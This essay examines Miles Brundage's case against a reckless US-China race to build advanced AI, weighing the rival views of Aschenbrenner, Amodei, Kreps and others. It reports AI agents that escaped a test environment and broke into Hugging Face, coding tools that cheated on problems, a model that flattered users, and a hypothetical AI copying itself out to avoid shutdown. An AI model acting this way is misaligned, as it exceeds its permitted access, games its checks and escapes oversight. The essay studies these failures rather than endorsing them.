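# Miles Brundage's case against a reckless US-China AI race

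## The call for an AGI Manhattan Project, and the case for racing China

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who spent six years at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and left in October 2024. He argues that an unrestrained race between the United States and China to build advanced AI would lead developers to neglect safety and could cause international crises. He accepts competition and supports limits on chip sales to China, but he wants both countries to hold to common safety standards. Many people in Washington and the AI industry believe instead that whoever builds the most powerful systems first will hold a lasting advantage, so the United States should get there as fast as it can. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress adopted this view and formally recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort that built the first atomic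 bombs during the Second World War.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for it, and Fortune (2026) reported that some computer scientists avoid the term for that reason, even as several leading companies say they are racing toward AGI. Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time, which a small number of companies build. Those companies depend on compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that trains and runs AI. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China and some other countries. A China hawk is someone who thinks the first priority of US policy should be to gain or keep an advantage over China. Hawks disagree about means, and many people who want an American lead do not want a state-run AGI project.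 Anthropic, the AI company that Dario Amodei runs, for example, argues for a lead of 12 to 24 months, secured partly by stopping evasion of the export controls.

### The commission's first recommendation

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000 to report each year on how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. The bipartisan commission can only recommend laws. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, dated 19 November 2024, contains 32 recommendations. All 12 members voted to approve the report as a whole, and they singled out ten recommendations as the most important.

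The first recommendation on that list is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and would provide the money. The secretary of defense would also give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of two priority levels in the Defense Department's ordering system. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before any others, so a chip maker would have to serve the AGI project ahead of its commercial customers.

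The commissioners left most of the design open. Michael Kuiken, one of the 12, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to run through "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". The recommendation gives no budget. It also attaches no safety conditions to the money, which matters for Brundage's argument about racing.

### Why race

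Jacob Helberg, another commissioner and then an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, summarised the case on the day the report came out. *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024), a Reuters article, reported his saying that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power" and that "China is racing towards AGI". If both statements are true, and if AGI could shift that balance, then coming second is a strategic defeat and the cost of a crash programme looks small.

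Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already made a much fuller argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how a national programme might work, says people in Silicon Valley had talked about the idea for years before Aschenbrenner brought it into the mainstream. He expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, because AI would take over the work of improving AI. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he writes that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and argues that an authoritarian state that had it could conquer abroad and exert total control at home. He thinks China has a clear path to being competitive once its leaders take AGI seriously, above all because American laboratories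 are so easy to steal from.

Theft is central to Aschenbrenner's case for government involvement in *IV. The Project*. All that spending produces a file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies it has the model. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could hold off a determined Chinese intelligence effort without vetting, monitoring and physical protection that only a state can provide. He also thinks it reckless to let a chief executive command a weapon this powerful. He therefore expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, probably a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud companies and the Pentagon, with a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site. He presents this mainly as a forecast but also calls it the only sane option, though he admits he is "not confident that a government project would be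 competent".

Of Aschenbrenner's arguments, the one about safety is the one cautious readers have most reason to take seriously, because he grants that racing is dangerous. He thinks the worst case is a tight race, in which each side abandons caution for fear that the other will get there first. His remedy is a "healthy lead," so he thinks the fast way to gain a big lead is also the safe way. He imagines that tests of a new system look ambiguous and the people in charge must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. They can wait if their rival is far behind, but not if it is close or if China already has their model's weights.

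Aschenbrenner's argument is weakest on whether a declared race would produce the big lead he wants or the tight contest he fears. The American lead was already thin soon after he wrote. Fox Business, in *China closes gap in AI model development*, quoted David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, as saying after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model in early 2025 that the United States was perhaps three to six months ahead in models. Aschenbrenner's three-month delay would use up at least half of that lead. Sacks still drew the hawkish conclusion, saying that winning would keep the United States the world's dominant power through the century.

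In January 2025, just after the inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war. But Wang did not want a Manhattan Project for AGI. Two months later he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which, as Fortune (2025) reported, warned that such a project would provoke hostile countermeasures.

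Several of these advocates stood to gain from the policy. Palantir and Scale AI both sell to the US government, and Aschenbrenner later founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to his own note for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). These interests are a reason to check the advocates' factual claims, but they don't refute the reasoning.

### What the commission's evidence supports

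Helberg's assertion that China is racing towards AGI is the factual claim that most needs checking. The commission set out its evidence on AI in a chapter called *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), which documents Chinese ambition well. In 2017 China's State Council adopted a plan to make the country a leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. The commission cites an estimate that state-led investment in the Chinese chip industry has exceeded $150 billion since 2014. China's share of the world's elite AI researchers, counted by where they work, rose from under 3 percent in 2019 to 12 percent in 2022, while the American share fell from 65 to 57 percent. Chinese companies were also getting around the export controls by renting restricted chips through cloud services, which the rules on physical exports did not clearly cover. The Chinese military was buying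 AI for drones, surveillance and targeting.

In the same chapter, the commission was equally clear that China trailed the United States in advanced chips, total compute and AI models. It cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Industry insiders put the gap in models at a year or more, and the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba put it at two years. The commission thought China was unlikely to catch up at scale on high-end AI chips on its own with current technology.

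None of this is evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, as the journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, pointed out on the day the report was published. Lovely found that the report, which is almost 800 pages long, mentions AGI only where it recommends that the United States race to build it, so it did not support the statement that Helberg, a member of the commission that wrote it, had made to Reuters. He read the 2017 plan as ordinary industrial policy, with a target for the size of the AI industry that was not far above market forecasts. He saw the closest precedent in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defence officials warned of a Soviet lead in nuclear missiles that did not exist.

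Lovely also listed technical errors that do appear in the chapter. It refers to "ChatGPT-3", which was never a product, calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model", and says that generative AI models "can transmit algorithms into text". These errors suggest that nobody with a technical background read the draft closely, but they don't affect the figures on chips and researchers. The definition of AGI is a more serious problem. The commission describes systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and then, in the same sentence, says they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Those are different thresholds, possibly reached years apart, and a programme to build AGI would need to specify which one was its goal.

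Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment. Less than three months later, Kuiken made a milder claim than Helberg's, telling Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed". The commission's members may have known more than they published, since they received classified briefings and put some of what they learned in a classified annex. Lovely's criticism does not settle this, and he did not assert that China was *not* racing. Still, the public case for a wartime mobilisation rested on a chapter that described a determined competitor a year or two behind, and the further claim of an AGI race was Helberg's own.

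### What became of the recommendation

People who fear AGI itself immediately criticized the proposal. The next day, the physicist Tegmark (2024) responded in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* that "an AGI race is a suicide race".

As of December 2026, the leading American laboratories are still separate private companies. Aschenbrenner predicted that they would merge, and his forecast has a year or two left to run. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order, and in the order he compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The mission is an Energy Department programme that combines AI with federal scientific data and supercomputers to speed up scientific research. It came from the White House, not Congress, and acquiring AGI is not its stated goal.

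The commission's later work departs somewhat from its 2024 recommendation. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper by its research working group, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a glossary box but focuses on factories and open models, which anyone may download and adapt. By the commission's account, Chinese laboratories have narrowed the performance gap with the best Western language models. China also uses AI across its manufacturing base, and that use generates specialised industrial data that American companies cannot easily match, even if their models stay ahead on tests. The group concludes that successful controls on training compute might not prevent this advantage. If that is right, a large part of the competition has no end point, and a programme to reach AGI first would not address it.

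### Brundage's view before the report

Brundage had stated his objection to racing four weeks before the commission published. He joined OpenAI in 2018 as a research scientist on its policy team and later became head of policy research. In his last role there, Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, he advised executives and the board on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for increasingly capable AI. His teams started OpenAI's outside testing programme and led its first system cards, which describe a model's risks and safeguards at release.

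Brundage announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he explained that he wanted to publish more freely and to be less biased, since people rightly question policy ideas that come from industry. He wrote that no frontier laboratory was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. He also called AGI an "overloaded phrase" because it suggests a single threshold, whereas he sees a series of levels. The commission's recommendation depends on such a threshold, since a country can win a race to AGI only if there is a point at which AGI has arrived.

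Brundage called the existing proposals on international competition "especially bad", citing the idea of racing a rival country as quickly as possible. He also criticised the cooperative alternatives, dismissing "CERN for AI", a proposed international laboratory modelled on the European physics centre, as vague. His main warning was that treating AI as a contest one side must lose makes developers more likely to cut corners on safety and security, and makes an attack on Taiwan more likely. Taiwan matters because, as the commission itself noted, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the advanced chips that American firms design.

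The post came before the commission's call for a Manhattan Project, so it responds to the race framing in general rather than to the commission. Brundage and the commission both supported funding the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. Brundage urged Congress to fund it so that the government would know where advanced AI chips go after they leave the country. The commission asked for more money for the office three places below the Manhattan Project in its list of recommendations.

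## Why Brundage expects an unrestrained race to end in disaster

Brundage set out his full objection to racing in "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", a chapter published in September 2025, eleven months after he left OpenAI. It appeared in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He grants that competition in AI has many benefits. But he argues that AI is advancing quickly and is hard to make safe and secure, and that the rewards for being first lead developers to cut corners, making international crises likely.

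### Fast progress in systems nobody fully understands

Brundage expects fast progress in AI for two reasons. The first is what computer scientist Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson", that large amounts of compute and data keep beating rules researchers write by hand. The second is reinforcement learning, in which a model that has already learned language practises hard problems by trial and error. A model trained this way does more than imitate people, so Brundage expects it to surpass them wherever its answers can be scored, as the program AlphaGo did at the board game Go.

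Brundage thought AI would probably be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. He expected that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people, unless someone made a serious effort to prevent it. He added that employers might still want people involved for other reasons.

The first forecast is hard to score, because Brundage named no test for "superhuman". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes AI agents that found and combined previously unknown software flaws in July 2026. That is expert work, but it covers one branch of coding and came more than six months after his date. As of December 2026, the second forecast has a year left. It had not come true in August, when OpenAI had to move staff onto security, safety and alignment, most of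 which is work at a computer. Brundage's argument can still hold if his forecasts are off by a year or two, because it requires only that capabilities improve faster than safeguards.

On safety, Brundage points out that nobody can review all the data that goes into AI systems and that researchers struggle to explain how the systems work internally. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, so coding models sometimes produce something that passes for a solution instead of solving the problem. Until recently, the best argument that a model was safe was that it was too weak to do much harm, and Brundage thinks that argument will soon no longer hold. On security, RAND researchers found in 2024 that the leading companies were years away from withstanding sophisticated state hackers. Like Aschenbrenner, Brundage concludes that rivals could steal much of an American lead.

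### Why careful developers speed up

The chapter largely assumes that being first is an advantage. Six years earlier, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examined this incentive more closely and described safety as a collective action problem. Every company would be better off if all of them took care, but each expects to gain by taking less care.

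In an example with invented numbers, two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. The table shows what each earns before accounting for the danger.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Now suppose that each fast developer adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which both would lose L points. Going fast gains A one point whatever B does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), but adds 0.1L to A's expected losses. A therefore does better by going fast if L is below 10, and the same is true for B. If L is 5, both go fast and each ends up with 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 1, instead of the 3 each would get if both were careful. If L is 20, going fast gains a developer 1 point but adds 2 to its expected losses, so both stay careful without any agreement.

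Much of the dispute therefore comes from different beliefs about L. Someone who pictures a disaster as an embarrassing product recall will put L at 1 or 2 and see ordinary competition, while someone who pictures a war, or AI that nobody can shut down, will put it far above 10 and think racing foolish even for the likely winner. The size of the prize also matters. If speed gained 5 points instead of 1, L would have to exceed 50 before caution was the better choice, and people who expect AGI to bring lasting military dominance think the prize is very large. L includes only the developers' own losses, and Askell and her co-authors expected companies to spend too little on preventing harm to everyone else.

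Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that the other side will cooperate, a larger shared gain when both do, a smaller loss for a party that cooperates alone, a smaller gain from cheating, and a larger shared loss when both cheat. Raising L encourages cooperation mainly by increasing that shared loss. Trust makes no difference in the illustration, because a party gains the same amount from speed whatever its rival does. Trust matters more when the parties meet repeatedly and can retaliate. But they warn that very rapid progress could make a repeated game more like a single round, which is a reason to take Brundage's forecasts seriously even if his dates turn out to be too early.

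The 2019 paper's weakest assumption is that the first company into a market wins. Brundage and his co-authors acknowledge that this is not always true, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, so they present their work as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios. They also ask why drug companies, which gain from speed too, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers hold those companies to a minimum standard. But they were writing about companies, and no regulator or court can hold the United States and China to a minimum standard in the same way.

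### Is rivalry to blame?

Corner-cutting means spending less on safety or security than a developer would if no rival were close behind. Much of the evidence for it consists of safety failures, which do not prove corner-cutting on their own because ignorance or bad management can also cause them.

Brundage's most direct evidence comes from the companies' own safety policies. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each written that they might relax their safeguards if others did. This shows that they expected rivals to affect their decisions, but not that they had already relaxed any safeguards.

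Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment to pause in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). As the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic wrote that the change was "driven by a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

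In the February version of its policy, Anthropic still promised to delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead, or if every competitor near the frontier had strong safety measures that Anthropic had yet to match. The first condition makes Aschenbrenner's argument for a "healthy lead" company policy. Neither condition covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the case Brundage worries about most. Anthropic issued three further versions of the policy by the end of May.

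This is the best evidence that rivalry weakens safety commitments, because Anthropic named rivalry as the reason. The evidence is limited, though, because Anthropic gave up only a promise about the future. It conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", kept its existing protections and added regular public reports on risk. A company also has an obvious interest in blaming its competitors for an unpopular decision.

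Brundage's evidence on testing is more ambiguous. Outside testers now get between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held finished models back for many months. He accepts that better procedures explain some of the change, but argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more known or easily discovered faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and users reported that Anthropic's Claude Code and other coding tools cheated on problems. But newer models are harder to test, and a company can miss a fault without rushing. Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 do allege that OpenAI rushed. According to MLex, in *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the plaintiffs' lawyers said that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal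 warnings. Even if they are right, OpenAI may not have rushed because of a rival.

Brundage's evidence shows that security at AI companies has been weak, but it does not establish why. A hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023, US authorities arrested a Chinese national on charges of stealing AI trade secrets from Google, and Anthropic did not claim protection against sophisticated attackers without state backing until May 2025. Eight days before that announcement, Anthropic had removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its standard had to stop. This looks like weakening the standard in order to meet it, but the company said that models at that level of capability did not warrant the extra protection, and it did not mention competitors.

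The most serious failure came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI attributes the break-in to several failures, none involving a competitor. Training had reinforced cheating, and the agents kept attempting tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The company had left off safeguards used in its public products so it could measure what the models could do. One internal team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not learn of its significance. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

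On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, as ABC News reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General blames a culture that put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims. They point to corner-cutting more than OpenAI's own account does, but they don't establish that competition caused it, because a company can pursue growth without a close rival.

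OpenAI's response counts against the strongest version of Brundage's premise. It paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, at "significant cost and delays to frontier research". So a leading developer can slow down on its own in a fiercely competitive market. But OpenAI did so after the damage was done, and Brundage wants developers to take such precautions beforehand.

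The July break-in is therefore much stronger evidence for his claim that these systems are hard to control than for his claim about rivalry. The evidence of rivalry concerns companies watching other companies, and none of it shows a developer taking a specific risk because of China.

### Four kinds of crisis

For the last step, Brundage assumes that private companies will keep leading AI development and that governments will get most of their frontier systems from them. Armed forces may adopt AI slowly at first, but he expects that being slower than a rival will become intolerable, which will make four kinds of crisis more likely.

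A flash war is the military equivalent of the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Automated systems on two sides respond to each other so fast that they do serious harm before anyone understands what is happening. Leaders in Cold War crises had at least a little time to talk and judge each other's intentions. Hotlines may be too slow for this kind of escalation, and Brundage saw no public sign that governments had done much to prepare.

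In a preemptive war, one state attacks to stop another from getting an AI capability that it fears, such as a way to neutralise its nuclear weapons. James Fearon, in the same volume, doubts that AI could do this, but Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe a rival can do. The Cold War became fairly stable only after both sides spent years on diplomacy, military contacts and the theory of deterrence. Brundage thinks the balance in AI could shift within weeks or months, as it already does between companies, which would leave no time for that kind of learning.

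The third crisis is a large biological or cyber attack by terrorists, criminals or even one person. Such attackers have usually lacked the scientists and laboratories they would need, but a capable model could make up for much of that. The model would not have to be the best in the world, and Brundage expects "good enough" models to spread faster than effective safeguards.

The fourth is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. Brundage distinguishes knowing what people want from caring about it. Modern models are good at knowing, but a model that pursues some other goal might copy itself out of its developer's network to avoid interference. In the July break-in, a limited case of this, the agents escaped their test environment and attacked another company before OpenAI stopped them.

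Of the four mechanisms, racing matters most for preemptive war, which can only happen between rivals. Terrorists could misuse a powerful model even if a careful monopolist had released it, so racing adds to that danger mainly by shortening the time for building defences. Brundage calls an international crisis or worse the likely default outcome but gives no probability for any of the four, so a reader can accept each mechanism and still doubt that disaster is likely.

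### Two rival answers: more speed, or the threat of sabotage

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the chapter before Brundage's that a faster race could be safer. She thinks the dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She starts from the security dilemma, a concept she takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis, in which steps one state takes to protect itself can look threatening to others, who respond in kind. Uncertainty makes this worse, as it did in the Berlin and Cuba crises of the early nuclear age. Kreps would shorten the uncertain period by moving quickly and openly, with published test results and visible measures of compute. She thinks that AGI, once it exists, could help leaders foresee how a crisis might escalate.

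Kreps and Brundage agree that states could blunder into war by misjudging each other. Much of their disagreement comes from timing. She puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so acceleration could remove many years of uncertainty. On Brundage's dates, only a couple of years remained, so acceleration could save little time. Her argument also depends on states being open about their progress. She admits this is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that hides it. She also did not foresee the difficulty exposed by the July break-in, when OpenAI took more than a week to connect its own agents to the attack. A foreign government watching OpenAI's published tests and compute would have learned even less.

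Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who want the United States to stay ahead, give the other answer in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They reject the commission's Manhattan Project because they think China would try to stop it before it succeeded. The site would be easy to see from a satellite and open to attack, and many of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. They rely instead on what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence must expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by covert means or cyberattack if possible and by bombing data centres as a last resort. They believe this standoff already exists and compare it to nuclear deterrence.

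They also argue that governments, like companies, would take excessive risks, a point Brundage's chapter depends on. Officials who believe that falling behind means defeat might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of their AI. The physicist Arthur Compton, by contrast, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The claim about officials is conjecture, but it is informed, because Schmidt used to run Google and Wang was running Scale AI at the time.

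In the illustration, the threat of sabotage reduces what a state can gain by going fast, so it could restrain a state that thinks L is small. But peace would then depend on the threat of a preemptive strike, which Brundage lists as a crisis. A state would have to decide when a rival's project had become intolerable, probably on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that rumours alone could cause alarm, and they want clear rules of escalation and more openness about data centres. Brundage would also allow force in extreme cases, but to enforce safety standards that states had set in advance. The threat of sabotage also does little to prevent ordinary corner-cutting, such as skipping a month of testing, because it is meant to deter bids for world domination.

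### How much of the lead safety would cost

Hawks still have a practical objection, that caution would lose the United States its lead. Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, estimated the financial cost of caution in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025). He looked at bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mainly require large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and protect whistleblowers. The testing might cost $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a next-generation model. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for the rules that campaigners would probably ask for next.

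Alexander put the American advantage in compute at ten to one. A 2 percent increase in training costs would reduce it to about 9.8 to one. He equated a tenfold advantage with one to two years of progress, so the 2 percent increase would set the United States back three to six days. He cited estimates that allowing sales of advanced chips to China could cut the advantage to about two to one, and noted that some of the loudest critics of safety rules favour those sales.

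Alexander's estimate covers paperwork and testing but not delay, which would do more to reduce the American lead. The three-month delay that Aschenbrenner imagined would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of one to two years, and far more of the smaller lead that Sacks described. The estimate shows that the rules then under discussion were a small burden and that fear of China was a poor reason to oppose them, but not that the United States could keep its lead through many such delays. Those rules also bind all the large American developers, so none of them loses ground to another by obeying. The evidence of weakened commitments is strongest for competition among those companies.

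## Whether the US can keep advanced AI to itself, and the case for talks with China

How much the United States should risk for a lead in AI depends partly on whether that lead could become a monopoly, and Brundage thinks it could not. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. By Brundage's count, it came about two months after OpenAI's similar model, o1. R1 alarmed many American politicians and investors, but Brundage saw nothing new in it. In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* (February 2025), he wrote that since 2018, AI that rivals people has kept turning out to be easier and cheaper to build than almost anyone expected.

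### Why Brundage expects no monopoly

Brundage thinks building powerful AI takes scale, meaning millions to billions of dollars' worth of compute and data, and skill, meaning dozens to hundreds of very good scientists and engineers. The methods for combining them are fairly simple. Each time OpenAI reached a new level of performance, other companies matched it within a few years at most, and usually within months. They generally spent much less because they could use tricks that researchers around the world had published. He concludes that the United States has no secret ingredient to protect.

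Brundage and Werner (2025) point out in *America First Meets Safety First* that China already has the skill to build advanced AI. It lacks scale, but they think Washington can only delay its access to more compute. They also argue that ten times as much compute gives much less than ten times the performance. They therefore expect multipolar AI, a world in which several countries have very powerful systems. Brundage thinks that even in second place, China would gain great military and economic power, and that only a war ruinous to both sides could stop it entirely.

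Brundage concedes that if AI systems take over the work of AI engineers, as Aschenbrenner expects, the result might be an "intelligence explosion" of rapid self-improvement, and the United States might end up with dramatically better models than China. His evidence that rivals catch up within months comes from years when people did the research, so we can infer little from it about what would happen once AI did most of that work.

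He also supports strict export controls, even though he thinks China will get powerful AI anyway, because he regards AI capability as a matter of degree. A country with more chips can train better models and run more copies of them, and models like R1 need a lot of compute each time someone uses them. Some commentators said the controls had backfired by forcing DeepSeek to become efficient. In an interview, *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (Schneider, 2025), he replied that if having fewer chips were an advantage, Washington should take chips away from American companies too. He said the controls were imperfect but were slowing China down. He wanted finer-grained rules that would let China use AI for civilian purposes, and a Commerce Department with enough staff to enforce them.

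### Amodei's case for a decisive lead

Anthropic's Dario Amodei drew a different lesson from the same release. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he estimated that V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, performed nearly as well as American models seven to ten months older. He had expected it to cost less to train, because he guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. He thought R1 had appeared while a new training method was still cheap enough for several companies to use, and that fewer would keep up as spending rose.

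Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He thought smugglers might hide $1 billion worth of chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion worth, so export controls would decide whether China got the chips it needed. If it did, it might put more of its talent and money into military uses than the United States did, and take a commanding lead. If it didn't, the United States and its allies would have such AI to themselves, at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, they might make that lead last. He wrote that he wanted to deny China military dominance, not AI's medical or economic benefits.

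Amodei and Brundage disagree less than they seem to, because China could eventually get every capability, as Brundage says, while the American lead persists, as Amodei says. In an example Amodei gives, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent and a $100 million model solves 60 percent. If an American developer spends $100 million, a Chinese one spends $10 million, and costs fall fourfold a year for both, the Chinese developer reaches 60 percent after about 20 months without spending any more, because costs fall tenfold in that time. The American developer has also improved by then and is still 20 months ahead.

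They disagree about how much a 20-month lead is worth. If progress is steady, China gets each new weapon or medicine less than two years after the US. If American AI begins to improve itself rapidly, the lead might be enough for the US to pull away for good. Diminishing returns don't settle the question. Amodei thinks spending ten times as much may take AI from an undergraduate's ability to that of someone with a PhD, and a modest difference in scores could matter a great deal in a laboratory or a war.

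Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, makes this case more fully. It describes a continuing contest with no finish line, which puts Anthropic closer to Brundage than to the commission. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories keep up partly by getting restricted American chips and partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If Washington stopped both, Anthropic believes, the American lead could grow to 12 to 24 months. China would still match the best American models of 2028, but not until 2029 or 2030.

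Anthropic also agrees with Brundage that a close race would make companies less careful, but its remedy is a bigger US lead. It reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When US government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures support talks at least as well as they support a lead, because a careless laboratory in second place can still release a model that helps someone make a weapon.

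In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding criticises Anthropic for repeatedly pushing back its forecasts and for assuming that countries can put new AI to use immediately. Anthropic does write that a government could field a new military capability in "weeks, not years". If armed forces take years, a lead of 12 to 24 months could end before the leading country had made much use of it. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrain.

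Amodei's view changed in autumn 2026, though not on who should lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower progress because AI was speeding up AI research and because of OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still supported export controls and rejected a pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he now wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety, and he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds its own successors. In January 2025 he had said that AI's ability to build better AI might make an American lead permanent. If Congress adopted his limits, the exception that Brundage conceded would become less likely and a multipolar world would become more likely.

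### The lead in late 2026

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models have changed little. Sacks put it at three to six months in early 2025. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put it at about six months, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. In May Anthropic put it at "at least several months". All three are judgements by interested parties, and comparisons between released models miss any that laboratories haven't released. Still, none suggests that the lead had grown to a year or more, or that China had caught up.

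The gap in chips is much wider. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces 4 percent as much total computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chip makers, but also the chips that Google and Amazon design. These numbers make Brundage's claim that China is too far along in chip-making to be stopped look weak, at least for the next few years.

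Efficient engineering, distillation and American chips help explain how Chinese laboratories stay close to American ones despite the scarcity of Chinese chips. US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, more than the $1 billion that Amodei thought smugglers could hide. The Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, using the loophole for rented chips that the commission described in 2024.

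The US moved to close that loophole on 19 November 2026. A new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Unnamed sources said that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost remote access to these chips entirely (The Business Times, 2026, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

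That forecast supports Anthropic's view that a shortage of compute is what holds Chinese laboratories back, but it comes from people whose interests are unknown, and Moonshot may find other suppliers. The rule is still a good test of the disagreement. If it is well enforced and Chinese models are still about six months behind at the end of 2027, skill and copying matter more than Anthropic believes. If they fall more than a year behind, Brundage will have underestimated what controls can do, though China will still be building powerful AI.

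### What a lead would buy

The political scientist James Fearon thinks a country would gain less from winning the AI race than either side of this debate tends to assume. His chapter in the RAND volume, which the editors summarise in Kreps and colleagues, addresses the fear that AGI would let one country disarm another. To do that, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, or build a defence that stopped nearly all of them, and it could not rehearse either against the rival itself. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep their controls off computer networks or find other ways to deliver them. Fearon concludes that even a country with a huge AI-driven advantage in wealth and conventional arms could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

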